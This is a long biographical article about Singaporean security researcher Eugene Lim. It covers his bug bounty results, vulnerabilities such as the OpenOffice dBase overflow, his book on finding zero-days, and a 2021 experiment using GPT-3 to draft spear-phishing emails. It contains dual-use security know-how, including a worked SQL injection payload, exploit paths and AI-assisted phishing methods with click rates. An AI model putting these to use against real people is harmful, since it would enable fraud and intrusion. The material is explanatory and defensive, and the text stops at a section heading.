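# Eugene Lim (spaceraccoon): bug bounty hunter, government security researcher and author

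## Bug bounty hunting and competition results, 2019 to 2021

Eugene Lim is a Singaporean security researcher who publishes as spaceraccoon and looks for vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in software and hardware. Stackforce's copy of his professional profile, *Eugene Lim*, lists him as Lead Cybersecurity Engineer since December 2023 at Open Government Products, a division of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech).

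Lim first became known as a bug bounty hunter. Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers for valid reports of vulnerabilities. These researchers, usually called white hat hackers, look for flaws with the system owner's permission and report them to the owner.

### How a bug bounty works

The owner first sets the scope, which is the list of systems outsiders may attack. A finding outside it earns nothing. Some programmes are open to anyone, while others admit only invited hackers. Many organisations hire a company such as HackerOne to register and rank the hackers and handle their reports. For the Singapore government's first such programme outside the defence ministry, GovTech put five websites and services in scope for three weeks and offered US$250 to US$10,000 per flaw, depending on severity (GovTech, 2018).

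A hacker who finds a flaw writes a report that explains how to reproduce it and what harm an attacker could do. Analysts at HackerOne or at the customer follow those steps. If the flaw is real and in scope, the customer's team confirms how serious it is, sets the reward and starts a fix. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* currently allows two to four business days for the first check and another four to ten days for the customer's review, with payment about two weeks after submission. The hacker may publish the details only with the customer's approval.

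Many reports earn nothing. HackerOne's *Report States* lists separate labels for reports with no reproducible flaw ("not applicable"), accurate reports that call for no action ("informative") and duplicates, which describe a flaw the customer already knows about, usually because another hacker reported it first. Duplicates make up 30 to 40% of submissions, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), and a researcher can spend weeks on a flaw and then find that someone else has already reported it.

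### How Lim started

Lim had a background in programming but not in security. He graduated from Yale University in 2018 with a double major in computer science and history, then returned to Singapore for national service, where he was a supply supervisor in a command and communications battalion. Tham (2019), in *NSF BUG HUNTER WINS BIG*, traces Lim's interest in security to the Army Cyber Defence Exercise of October 2018, in which he and other defenders responded to attacks on simulated networks. According to Lim's own profile, he also helped develop the exercise's technical scenarios.

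The first government programme opened that December. Lim told CybersecAsia (2019) that he had two weeks to prepare and knew nothing about hacking. He found one flaw, but someone else had reported it about an hour earlier.

He then taught himself by reading HackerOne's e-book on web hacking, working through exercises on Hacker101, the company's training site, and joining its online community. Two months after he started on HackerOne, he earned his first bounty, from the Singaporean ride-hailing company Grab.

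Lim also built npm-scan with Matthew Wong and Bernard Lim. They began it at a hackathon in December 2018 and presented it at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2019. JavaScript programmers use npm to download packages of one another's code, and one package can depend on more than 2,000 others. Existing checks compared packages with a database of known problems, while npm-scan searched the code itself for suspicious commands. In The Daily Swig's *A scanner darkly*, Lim gave the example of a package that looks up a site's content security policy (the rules on what a page may load and run), which a legitimate package would rarely need to do.

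The team struggled to find samples for writing such rules because npm removes malicious packages once someone reports them. They asked other developers for copies and set up a shared collection, npm-zoo. Evidence that the scanner worked was thin. It caught one malicious package that someone had reported in January, and Wong took this as proof that it would keep catching new ones. A single hit on a known sample can't show that, or how often the scanner would flag harmless code.

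### The 2019 government and defence programmes

GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) ran another programme from 8 to 28 July 2019, covering nine systems. GovTech's *31 vulnerabilities remediated in second Government Bug Bounty Programme* (2019) records 290 participants, 31 valid vulnerabilities and US$25,950 in rewards. Lim came first with nine findings and US$8,500, just under a third of the money.

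Other accounts name a different winner of the "second" programme because they number the programmes differently. HackerOne (2019) called the programme that ended in January 2019 the Singapore government's second, since the defence ministry had run one in 2018. GovTech's *What you need to know to be a white hat hacker* (2019) used the same numbering when it introduced Samuel Eng, a security consultant, as the second programme's Singaporean champion. It credits Eng with four of 26 bugs, and 26 is the total for the January programme, in which Lim had only his duplicate. CSA's *Second Government Bug Bounty Programme Expanded to Cover More Systems* (2019) and GovTech's own results count the January programme as the first edition and July's as the second. By that numbering, Eng was the top Singaporean in the first edition and Lim won the second.

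The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) held its second bug bounty programme from 30 September to 21 October 2019. According to MINDEF's *Defence Networks and Systems Strengthened Through Second Bug Bounty Programme* (2019), 305 hackers tested 11 systems and submitted 52 reports. Twenty were valid, and the ministry paid US$16,000 in total. Lim submitted eight of the 20 and received the Top Bug Hunter award. He also received the First Reported Bug award for a flaw he found within an hour of the programme's opening.

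It is unclear how much time this took. Lim estimated that he hunted for about ten hours a week. Tham repeats that figure but also describes typical weekends when Lim hunted from 11am to 6pm, took a short break and continued until 2am. One day like that would probably use up the ten hours.

He came first again in the third government programme, which ran from 18 November to 8 December 2019. HackerOne (2020) reported nearly 300 participants, 13 systems, 33 valid vulnerabilities and US$30,800 in bounties. It listed Eng and Nicholas Lim as the others in the top three but gave no individual totals.

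### His account of method, and his case for bounties

Lim described bug hunting to CybersecAsia as about 80% reconnaissance and discovery and 20% exploitation. The hunter usually can't see an application's source code, so has to work out how it behaves, mostly by studying web traffic and the JavaScript it sends to the browser. Exploiting a flaw is usually fairly simple once it has been found, though getting past a defence can take some creative thinking.

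Eng probably disagrees with Lim less than he seems to. Hammond (2021), in *Meet the hacker*, reports Eng's complaint that most people spend 90% of their time on reconnaissance and end up not hacking at all. But Eng was advising beginners to learn the fundamentals first, and Lim's 80% includes discovering the vulnerability, which many people would already count as hacking.

Lim argued that bounties get a company's systems checked in more ways because they bring in many hackers, each of whom often specialises in certain attacks or looks only for certain flaws. He thought a company without a bounty programme should at least have a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw, because it is better to hear about unknown problems than to let them cause damage later. GovTech had just opened a standing disclosure programme, on 1 October 2019, for all the government's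 internet-facing web and mobile applications. Its reason was that a bounty programme runs for a limited time and covers a fixed set of systems.

Some research supports the coverage argument. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* cites studies which found that bounties are economically efficient and turn up more bugs. It also describes drawbacks, as competition produces duplicate reports and researchers flock to new programmes in search of higher payouts and easier bugs. MINDEF's results are consistent with both the benefits and the drawbacks. Had the ministry relied on Lim alone, it would have missed 12 of the 20 flaws, but it took 304 other people to find those 12. The government has kept the format. CFOtech Asia's *Singapore rewards researchers with USD $250,000 for bug bounties* (2025) reports four rounds in a year under a new operator, YesWeHack, with around 250 vetted researchers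 in each.

### Live events and the HackerOne Elite

In November 2019 Lim took part in H1-213, a two-day live hacking event in Los Angeles whose targets belonged to the US Air Force, the UK Ministry of Defence and the internet company Verizon Media. HackerOne based invitations mainly on critical findings, consistency and community involvement (HackerOne, 2019), so the field was stronger than an open programme would draw.

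HackerOne, which organised the event, names spaceraccoon as its Most Valuable Hacker in *Live hacking the U.S. Air Force, UK Ministry of Defence*, among more than 60 participants who shared over US$600,000. The basis for the title is less clear. Lim had the "highest signal" on the defence day, and HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* defines signal as accuracy, or how often a hacker's reports are valid. Other hackers earned the most reputation points and found the best bug that day, and Lim won no individual awards on the Verizon Media day.

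HackerOne did not publish the basis for the overall award, and its practice varied between events. For a Las Vegas event earlier in 2019, HackerOne said honours depended on valid submissions, reputation score and total bounties. HackerOne's *H1-415 Live Hacking Event Delivers to Customers, Community, and Hackers* describes a vote by the host companies and HackerOne. At H1-213, the hackers worked in teams on the first day, which makes the basis for the award harder to determine.

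Facebook's invitation-only conference, BountyCon, included a live hacking contest. Lim entered in 2020, started late because of an administrative problem, and targeted Gameroom, an obscure Windows program for playing Facebook games. He describes his work in *Applying Offensive Reverse Engineering to Facebook Gameroom*.

He first found that Gameroom loaded its settings from a file in an unsafe way, so a doctored file could make it run any program. Facebook did not count this because an attacker would already need some access to the victim's computer to replace the file, and Gameroom ran with no more privileges than the user had.

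The second finding involved links beginning with "fbgames:", which opened Gameroom. Gameroom took a game's identifier from the link and added it to a Facebook address without checking that the identifier belonged to a game, so a link could open any Facebook page in Gameroom's window. An old style of page could hold a tab with outside code, but reaching the tab required an extra parameter, and Gameroom discarded anything after the identifier in the link's path. Lim found another routine in the program that would add the parameter. His code then ran in Gameroom's built-in browser, which was Chromium 63 when the current version was 86. He crashed the browser with a published demonstration of a 2018 flaw but did not build a full takeover. Facebook rated the report High and fixed the problem.

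Lim wrote that this put him in the top ten. GovTech, his employer by then, said in its promotional article *SG got talent* that he came sixth, but no ranking published by Facebook confirms this. The article is also the only source for a Best Team award at a PayPal event.

The organiser's record, Hacker101's *Introducing 2021 HackerOne Elite*, lists spaceraccoon among five new members of the HackerOne Elite, also called H1-Elite. HackerOne selected the members, so this was not a contest result. A year later, HackerOne's *H1-702 Las Vegas Day 3* (2022) gave the criteria as community, consistency and criticality (how serious the submissions were). Community has little to do with technical skill. Speaker biographies such as InfoconDB's *Eugene Lim* say that HackerOne picked him from a pool of one million registered hackers. That is the number of accounts on the platform, which gives little indication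 of how many people were serious candidates.

Lim's profile also claims second place worldwide in a HackerOne quarterly ranking. This may well be right, but it rests on his word.

### What the rankings measure

HackerOne's main leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a valid report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with that programme's average. A report judged not applicable loses the hacker 5 points. One valid report with an exceptionally large bounty therefore earns 57 points, while four with small bounties earn 68. A high rank shows that a hacker regularly files valid reports, but not whether they found a few very difficult flaws or many ordinary ones.

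*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) describes the link between effort and pay as partly random, since nobody knows in advance whether a bug exists or how long it will take to find. Luck also played a part in January 2019, when a valid finding earned Lim nothing because someone else had reported it an hour earlier.

Reviewers may also be somewhat inconsistent. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), which covers 9,942 disclosed reports, offers preliminary evidence that nearly identical reports can get different outcomes and that reporters with higher reputations do slightly better. Early success can therefore make later success easier, since reputation also brings opportunities. Hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) said that it helped them get private invitations and that beginners struggled to build it.

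None of this explains away Lim's 2019 results. He won in July with only about half a year of experience, and luck is an unlikely explanation for three first places in a row against fields of around 300. He led in July mostly because he found more flaws. His nine findings earned an average of about US$940 each, compared with roughly US$790 for everyone else's. Four of the 31 flaws were high severity, but GovTech did not say who found them.

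All three wins came from the same kind of contest, a three-week search of internet-facing government systems, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of security work, such as taking apart a desktop program. BountyCon tested that more directly, and Lim spent part of his limited time there on a flaw that Facebook would not count. He concluded that he should look for a way to attack remotely before digging into the code.

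## Vulnerability research and the phishing experiment at GovTech

Lim joined GovTech in March 2020, and taking desktop programs apart became part of his job. Stackforce lists him as a cybersecurity engineer there until August 2022 and as a senior cybersecurity engineer from February to December 2023. Conference programmes from 2021 and 2022 give his title as "Associate Cybersecurity Specialist" or "Cybersecurity Specialist", apparently for the same job.

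He spent the six months in between as a consultant software engineer at GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store, test and release code. His profile describes this as an attachment from GovTech, so he probably remained a government employee. He worked with more than ten teams on machine-readable descriptions of GitLab's programming interfaces, and ran a project to test GitLab's software with the company's own tool for finding faults in such interfaces. Back at GovTech, he built a scanner for source code from across the government and trained other developers in automated code review. These details come from his own account, and the conference programmes confirm only that he was at GovTech in August 2021, March 2022 and August 2022.

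### The red team label

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to test its defences. Lim's best-known project at GovTech was this kind of work, a simulated phishing attack, but *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021), the slides for a talk on the project, gives his field as application security and vulnerability research. It lists red teaming as a field for each of his three co-authors, Glenice Tan, Tan Kee Hock and Timothy Lee.

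Some evidence points the other way. According to his profile, Lim led attack simulations and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. One example in the slides uses Lim himself as the target and places him in GovTech's Advanced Cyber Attack Simulation unit. The phishing project was itself a red team operation.

Lim did red team work, probably in a unit set up for it, but he specialised in finding flaws in software. "Security researcher" is the better short description, and it matches his biography for a 2022 talk, *You Have One New Appwntment*, which describes his work at GovTech as security research and tools for securing code.

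### The OpenOffice flaw

Lim's best-documented find from these years is CVE-2021-33035, a flaw in the free office suite Apache OpenOffice. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

OpenOffice can open dBase files, an old database format, and show them as spreadsheets. The start of each file gives the type and length of each field in the data, and the type and length can contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *OpenOffice Vulnerability Exposes Users to Code Execution Attacks* explains that a program may use one to decide how much memory to set aside and the other to decide how much data to copy there. If the data is too long for the space, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow.

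*CVE-2021-33035*, Apache's public notice (Fisher, 2021), confirmed that OpenOffice copied certain fields without checking their size. An attacker could therefore write a file that made OpenOffice run the attacker's code when someone opened it.

Lim started from the file format and tried several programs that read it. He used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed files and looking for crashes. A fairly crude fuzzing template exposed flaws in both OpenOffice and a smaller program, Scalabium dBase Viewer. He then read OpenOffice's source code to find the cause.

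A crash alone does not give an attacker control. OpenOffice had two standard protections, one that shuffles the layout of memory and another that stops the computer from running data as if it were code. Lim found that one bundled component lacked both, which let him show that the flaw was exploitable.

Automated scanners had missed this familiar type of error even though OpenOffice's source code is public. SecurityWeek reports that scanners such as LGTM had checked the suite's Python and JavaScript but not its C++, where the flaw was. Lim concluded that people should check what their tools cover.

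He reported the flaw to Apache in May 2021 and agreed to a publication date of 30 August. Scalabium's sole developer fixed the same kind of flaw in June, two days after hearing about it. Apache corrected its public source code but took much longer to release a finished version. Lim published the details on 18 September, after presenting them at HackerOne's Hacktivity conference. Four days later, according to Help Net Security's *A malicious document could lead to RCE in Apache OpenOffice (CVE-2021-33035)* (2021), users could still get the fix only in test builds. Apache announced the corrected version, 4.1.11, on 7 October.

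For nearly three weeks, anyone could read about a flaw that most OpenOffice users had no ordinary way to fix. There is still a reasonable case for publishing when Lim did. Apache had had about four months, and the agreed date had passed. The project had a history of slow security fixes because it lacked developers, so waiting longer might not have achieved much. Attackers could also have worked out the flaw from the corrected source code, whether or not Lim wrote about it. His later language-model tool watches for fixes of this kind. Users could also switch to the related suite LibreOffice, which Lim confirmed did not have the flaw.

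Fisher's notice rated the flaw's severity "high", and INCIBE's *CVE-2021-33035* (2021), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also rates it high, at 7.8 out of 10. Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2021-33035*, the project's advisory, rates it "moderate" and mentions no known attacks. The advisory's rating may be lower because the victim has to open a malicious file. Both Apache notices credit Lim and GovTech with the discovery.

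### Other flaws and conference talks

Lim's profile lists two more CVEs from his time at GovTech. It links CVE-2020-7788 to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and CVE-2021-38646 to Microsoft Office. According to his conference biographies, the Office flaw, like the one in OpenOffice, let an attacker run code remotely.

The total number of flaws he has found is harder to establish. GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index of the people named in security advisories, has 22 credits under variants of "Eugene Lim". Ten name GovTech or link to his website. One of these is shared with a GovTech colleague, Sng Jay Kai, for a flaw in Apache Sling, a framework for building websites. The other 12 credits give only the name, which is fairly common, so some may belong to someone else. A single flaw may also appear in more than one advisory.

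He also kept building tools, including a social engineering honeypot that he presented at Black Hat USA in 2020. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving an attacker access or information, and a honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers so that defenders can notice and study them.

In a talk at the ShmooCon conference on 25 March 2022, *Why No One Pwned Synology at Pwn2Own and TianFu Cup This Year*, Lim and Loke (2022) examined storage devices made by Synology. Pwn2Own and TianFu Cup are contests that pay for working attacks on popular products. Several Pwn2Own entrants had cracked a Synology device in 2020. The following year Synology doubled the prize to US$40,000, but nobody produced a working attack on either of the two eligible models.

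An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security, because the best attackers may have picked other targets. Lim and his GovTech colleague Loke Hui Yi had better evidence because they had tried the attack themselves. They found a handful of vulnerabilities but could not combine them into a complete remote attack. They attributed this to Synology's layered defences, which limited the damage any one flaw could do. The talk described the coding techniques behind these defences so that other developers could copy them.

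At DEF CON on 13 August 2022, Lim (2022) presented *You Have One New Appwntment*, on iCalendar, the standard format for calendar invitations. The format dates from 1998 and lets software makers add their own properties. Lim demonstrated vulnerabilities caused by these additions in Apple Calendar, Google Calendar, Microsoft Outlook and VMware Boxer. Many calendar programs process an invitation as soon as it arrives, so an attack could work without the victim clicking anything. Vendors had abandoned some of the risky properties years earlier, but old code still recognised them. Lim argued for a stronger common standard in place of each company's private additions.

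### The 2021 phishing experiment

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away information such as a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which tends to work better but takes more effort. Lim and his three colleagues wanted to know whether commercial AI services could do much of that work for a red team, and therefore for a criminal too.

OpenAI had only recently opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers, in June 2020. Lim and colleagues cited an estimate that training such a model would cost US$4.6 million, while using it through OpenAI cost six cents per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

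The team presented the results at Black Hat USA on 5 August 2021, according to Tan and Lim's abstract for *Turing in a Box*. They presented them again at DEF CON the next day in a talk titled *Hacking Humans with AI as a Service* (Lim, Tan and Tan, 2021). CS Hub's speaker biography credits Lim with leading the research.

The team ran three authorised exercises, each with two stages. They first sent general phishing messages, some written by people and some drafted by GPT-3, with harmless links that only recorded who clicked. People who clicked then received a tailored message, which the team produced by combining GPT-3 with a personality-analysis service meant for sales and recruitment. The team counted how many recipients of the tailored messages visited a site and how many entered data there.

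People still selected and edited GPT-3's drafts, so "AI-generated" overstates how independent the system was. One draft cited Singapore's data protection law, which made it more convincing, but it also had a made-up link and a deadline that had already passed.

The slides give the following numbers of recipients:

| Exercise | First stage, GPT-3-assisted | First stage, human-written | Second stage, GPT-3-assisted |
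|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 117 | 117 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Press reports say 200 colleagues were targeted, and a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails*, repeats the figure. The first stage adds up to 152 people if everyone received both kinds of message, or 304 if each kind went to a separate group, so 200 was probably a rough figure. It is also unclear whether the targets consented. SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input* calls them volunteers, while the slides mention only that the exercises were authorised.

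Lim told the Black Hat audience that the GPT-3-assisted messages did significantly better in two of the three exercises. The human-written messages did very slightly better in the other. He said the click rate reached 60% in the first exercise with tailoring. SC Media reports that up to 80% of people went on to fill in a form.

Those percentages come from very few people. Only five received a tailored message in the first exercise, so 60% is three people. In exercise C, each click changed the first-stage rate by ten percentage points. Exercise B provides most of the evidence, with 117 recipients for each kind of message.

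The second stage also can't show that tailoring worked. Everyone in it had already fallen for one phishing message, so a high click rate was likely whatever the next message contained. The team sent no human-written spear phishing for comparison because the human-written messages had done poorly in the first stage. However, browsers flagged the AI system's phishing site as dangerous, which may have lowered its results.

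*Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a press report in which the researchers acknowledged other limits. The sample was small, and the targets had similar jobs and locations. Insiders who knew what would sound normal at work also prepared both kinds of message. Both kinds had this advantage, so it matters less for the comparison, but an outsider using the same services might have got far fewer clicks. The team was also comparing its own new system with its usual way of working.

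The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that edited GPT-3 text could work about as well as a red team's ordinary phishing messages in one workplace. The evidence that it worked better is weaker, and the evidence for the claim about personalisation is weaker still.

### The proposed defences

The team tried to detect AI-written text by extending GLTR, a tool that measures how predictable each word is to a language model. People tend to use unpredictable words more often than models do. When the team used GPT-3 to make the predictions, words outside its top 100 appeared 7.23 times as often in human-written samples as in samples from GPT-3. The ratio was 4.57 for the older GPT-2 and 2.88 for versions of GPT-2 with extra training.

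The falling ratios show that the method worked best on text from the same model used for detection, which is a weakness because an attacker can choose a different model. In their abstract, Tan and Lim promised a framework that could "accurately distinguish" AI text from human text, but the conclusion in the slides was more cautious, describing automated detectors as brittle and dependent on the model. The team thought it was more promising to have people judge the text with help from such a tool.

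Its other proposals put more responsibility on the companies selling AI. OpenAI reviewed applications before launch and watched for misuse, but some competitors offered instant access without checking an email address. Lee argued that suppliers should be the first line of defence, with rules on acceptable use and records that investigators could audit. For employers, the team recommended a simple way to report suspicious emails and regular training with simulated attacks. However, the slides also cite a 2020 benchmark in which 19.8% of employees clicked on a phishing link even though their employers had a training programme.

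### Scale and quality

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, thought the comparison of click rates missed the main danger. He argued that AI could produce tailored messages in far greater numbers, whether or not each one was as good as a person's. A criminal who can send a thousand times as many messages doesn't need as high a success rate.

The 2021 experiment provides little evidence about mass-produced phishing because it involved only 17 tailored messages. Lim reported that the system saved staff time, but he presented that as a qualitative improvement.

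In a later and much larger experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). About 3.9% clicked on generic messages, 10.0% on messages personalised by AI and 24.2% on messages personalised by hand. AI personalisation cost around US$0.03 per email.

This supports Schneier. People still wrote the most effective messages, but at those rates the AI system spent about 30 cents on personalisation for each click. To match that, a person would have to research and write each email for roughly seven cents. The gap in quality may also have narrowed since then, because the researchers used fairly simple models that ran on their own machines. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, a smaller study with 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen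 and colleagues (2026) found the same click rate, 54%, for messages from human experts and fully automated ones.

Lim and his colleagues were right about the direction of travel, and early. Their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

### Technical Reference 99:2021

Lim also had some part in Singapore's first guidance on AI security, the Information Technology Standards Committee's *Artificial intelligence (AI) security* (2021), also known as Technical Reference 99:2021 (TR 99:2021). The 21-page document is for managers who have to make security decisions while an AI system is still being designed. It deals mostly with attacks on AI systems, unlike the phishing study, in which AI was the attacker's tool.

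Nanyang Technological University (NTU) led the year-long research behind it, which drew on 30 professionals from industry, universities and government. They launched the document on 16 March 2022. Its four case studies cover content filters, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and malware detection. A failure in any of these could cause harm, such as a patient getting the wrong diagnosis.

According to his CS Hub biography, Lim joined the Artificial Intelligence Technical Committee, the industry-led group that supported the work. NTU does not name him among the work's leaders. He may have been one of the 30 contributors, but no public record shows what he wrote or advised. In July 2026 IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, still listed the guidance among the committee's standards, alongside a new technical reference on cybersecurity for applications built on large language models.

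## The book and security engineering at Open Government Products

*From Day Zero to Zero Day* (Lim, 2025) teaches the kind of research Lim had done at GovTech. No Starch Press published the 344-page book in August 2025. It shows readers how to find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that someone knows about or exploits before the software's maker has a fix, and how to report them to the maker.

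The technical publisher O'Reilly offers *From Day Zero to Zero Day* on its subscription learning platform, where it lists the book as "beginner to intermediate". Help Net Security's reviewer thought it valuable for a narrower group, professionals who have done red teaming or penetration testing but feel lost when they try to find an original vulnerability. The reviewer's description is probably the better guide to who should read the book, because it moves from reading source code to taking compiled programs apart within a few chapters.

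### How the book is organised

Lim first explains how to choose a target, then gives three chapters each to code review, reverse engineering and fuzzing. The last chapter covers writing a good report, coordinating publication with the software's maker and using this kind of research to protect an organisation. In every chapter, readers rediscover flaws that already have CVE numbers, using only the tools and techniques Lim teaches.

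Known flaws make good exercises because readers can check their answers. But readers who know that a program contains a flaw skip a hard part of the job, deciding where to look and when to give up. The opening chapter on targets partly makes up for this.

### Taint analysis

Taint analysis follows data that an outsider controls as it moves through a program. The point where the data enters is the source, and an operation that could do harm with it is a sink. If the data can reach a sink without an effective check, the program probably has a vulnerability.

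Take an invented clinic website where patients type in a booking reference to see their appointment. Three lines of code do the work:

```
ref = form["reference"]
query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE ref = '" + ref + "'"
database.run(query)
```

The first line is the source. A visitor can type anything, so `ref` is tainted. The second line joins that text to a database command, which taints `query` too. The third line is the sink, where the database runs the command.

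When a patient types `A123`, the database returns one booking. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1`, which changes the command to select every booking where the reference is blank or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker gets all the clinic's bookings. Security researchers call this SQL injection, after the database language SQL.

In a real program, the same path may run through dozens of files. Lim recommends working backwards from sink to source. A large program takes in data at many points and does nothing dangerous with most of it, so starting from the dangerous operations usually wastes less time. The researcher must then check that an outsider can reach the code, which the next chapter covers.

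### Variant analysis

A programmer who built one database command this way may well have built others, and colleagues may have copied the code. Variant analysis uses a known bug to search for similar ones. The researcher works out what made the original code unsafe, describes that as a pattern and searches for matches. Lim teaches this with CodeQL and Semgrep, two automated code analysis tools, and shows how to search many projects at once.

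Choosing how general to make the pattern is difficult. A search for the clinic's exact second line would find only copies of it, while a search for any command containing a variable would find many more flaws, along with a lot of harmless code that someone has to read and rule out.

Lim has used a similar approach on browser extensions. On Spaceraccoon's Blog, he describes two vulnerabilities that affected millions of users and shows how to find more by querying a large dataset and analysing code automatically.

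### Reverse engineering and coverage-guided fuzzing

Researchers often have only a compiled program, without its source code. In the reverse engineering chapters, Lim applies the same idea of sources and sinks to these programs. Readers use Ghidra to turn a program back into something like source code, Frida to observe and change it while it runs, and angr to work out which inputs would reach a particular point.

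Fuzzing, the technique Lim used on OpenOffice, requires less understanding of the program. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which Lim teaches with the tool AFL++, looks for crashes and records which parts of the code each input reaches. The fuzzer makes small random changes to a sample file and runs the program on the result. If the changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Otherwise, it usually discards the file.

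This can save an enormous amount of guessing. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with the right four bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program checks one byte at a time, though, a correct first byte takes it to a new line of code. The fuzzer keeps that file and moves on to the second byte. It now needs about 256 tries for each byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, if it always changes the right one. (This doesn't work if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a partly correct guess then reaches nothing new.)

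The researcher usually has to write a harness, a small program that passes each input to the part of the target worth testing. Fuzzing mainly finds flaws that crash a program. The clinic's website would not crash while exposing all its bookings, so a fuzzer could easily miss a flaw that taint analysis would catch.

### Reception

Help Net Security praised Lim for not glossing over the hard parts and for breaking the work into smaller steps that readers can repeat. Of the two foreword writers, Jacob Soo called the book a practical guide that goes beyond theory, and Shubham Shah valued the way it starts with the fundamentals. Their comments mention no shortcomings, but they appear on the book's own website, where criticism is unlikely. Help Net Security didn't name any shortcomings either.

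According to its table of contents, the book lacks a chapter on language models among its 11 chapters, though by 2026 Lim was using one of these models to watch public code for security fixes.

Lim has made "hundreds of vulnerability disclosures" since 2020, according to his author biography, which is the only source for that figure. The index of security advisories lists 22 credits under his name. Both figures could be right, because companies often fix flaws in their own websites without requesting a CVE.

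### Lim's post at Open Government Products

Lim wrote for the newsletter of Open Government Products (OGP) while he was responsible for security there. Stackforce describes the job he took up in December 2023 as building a team to prevent, detect and contain attacks. The newsletter listed him as Lead Cybersecurity Engineer in April and June 2025. GovTech Singapore's *Meet the Team*, last updated in March 2025, still lists him as a Senior Cybersecurity Engineer on the XCA product, but he held that title before he joined OGP and the listing is probably out of date.

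The latest evidence that he held the post is from about spring 2026, when Stackforce's copy of his profile still listed it as current. No public statement from Lim or OGP confirms that he still held it in late 2026.

*Lead Security Engineer*, a job advertisement that OGP was running in February 2026, said the role existed partly to "resolve key-person risk", which means that too much depended on one person. It did not name Lim or say whether the new engineer would replace anyone. Lim's profile still listed his job at OGP a couple of months later, so OGP may have wanted a second senior engineer.

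### Security in an organisation of small teams

OGP has been a GovTech division since July 2019. According to GovInsider's *An engineer as civil servant*, it has delivered more than 40 products and had nearly 200 staff in 2026, about twice as many as in 2024. Its director, Li Hongyi, prefers small teams that run many experiments and make their own decisions. Two engineers built its parking app. But some products handle very sensitive information. These include the COVID-19 vaccination systems and FormSG, which government agencies use to collect classified data.

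OGP's stated approach is to build "guardrails and secure-by-default building blocks" so that anyone can easily deliver a secure product. A secure-by-default component is safe unless a developer deliberately makes it unsafe. If a central security team had to approve every change, OGP would lose much of the speed it was set up to provide.

Lim was working on something similar before he joined. According to his profile, in 2023 he proposed and prototyped a "Golden Path" framework for automating security at GovTech. In software engineering, a "golden path" is a ready-made way to build something that is also the easiest.

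### "Busywork Generators" and "Frictionware"

Lim explained his approach in a series of essays on cybersecurity antipatterns, which are common solutions that tend to make things worse. OGP published "Busywork Generators" on 17 April 2025 and "Frictionware" on 10 June.

*When Security Creates Chaos* (2025) summarises the first essay. In Lim's fictional example, a security specialist introduces a tool that scans code for flaws. The tool produces an overwhelming number of alerts, many of them false. Developers have to deal with them all, so they lose interest while the paperwork grows. The causes of the flaws remain, so the alerts keep coming. Lim warns on his blog that such work can eventually take up most of a security programme's resources and attention.

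Suppose a scanner produces 200 alerts for each of 40 products, each alert takes 15 minutes to check, and one in ten is real. Checking all 8,000 would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and 1,800 of those hours would be spent on false alarms. Meanwhile, the developers would still be writing code in the same unsafe way.

Lim would look for the root cause and change how people build the software. The clinic's developers could use a database component that accepts only parameterised queries. These send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. The developers would not have to remember the danger, and there would be no alert to check.

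Lim had also built a scanner for code from across the government. His fictional example shows how a scanner can backfire, but not how often that happens.

### The case for scanning

A new component doesn't protect old code that doesn't use it. Someone still has to find the unsafe queries that developers wrote earlier, and a scanner can do this with little effort. Lim's research shows that scanning too little can leave flaws undetected, as the OpenOffice flaw survived partly because scanners had not checked the relevant code.

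It is also hard to know which root causes to fix without first finding some flaws. The host of a security podcast makes this argument in *Golden Gate bridge* (2026). The host wishes that security teams would use the flaws they find as a reason to eliminate whole classes of them, but wonders whether this is attainable. The host's example is also a database command built by joining text, and the proposed remedy is a rule requiring parameterised queries.

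Lim teaches readers to use scanners, and OGP lists Semgrep among its tools. A researcher who uses a scanner to search for variants weeds out the false alarms and reports only the real flaws, while a security team that forwards every alert leaves that work to the developers.

Semgrep's developer largely agrees with Lim about the problem. In *Security Should Be the Path of Least Resistance*, the company says that long lists of possible defects and false alarms discourage people from using scanners. It sells a scanner, so it unsurprisingly recommends making the tools easier to use. That would reduce the busywork, but developers would still be fixing the same kind of flaw repeatedly.

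Preventive measures can also miss flaws. Lim found cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser, in Microsoft Whiteboard and in Excalidraw, a drawing tool that Meta uses in Messenger. He was interested in Meta because it had mostly eliminated this type of flaw, so any that remained could show what its strategy had missed. The flaws he found involved the clipboard, and he says typical code scanners also seem to miss flaws of this kind. An organisation that follows his advice therefore still needs people to look for flaws by hand.

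### Mandatory controls and useful friction

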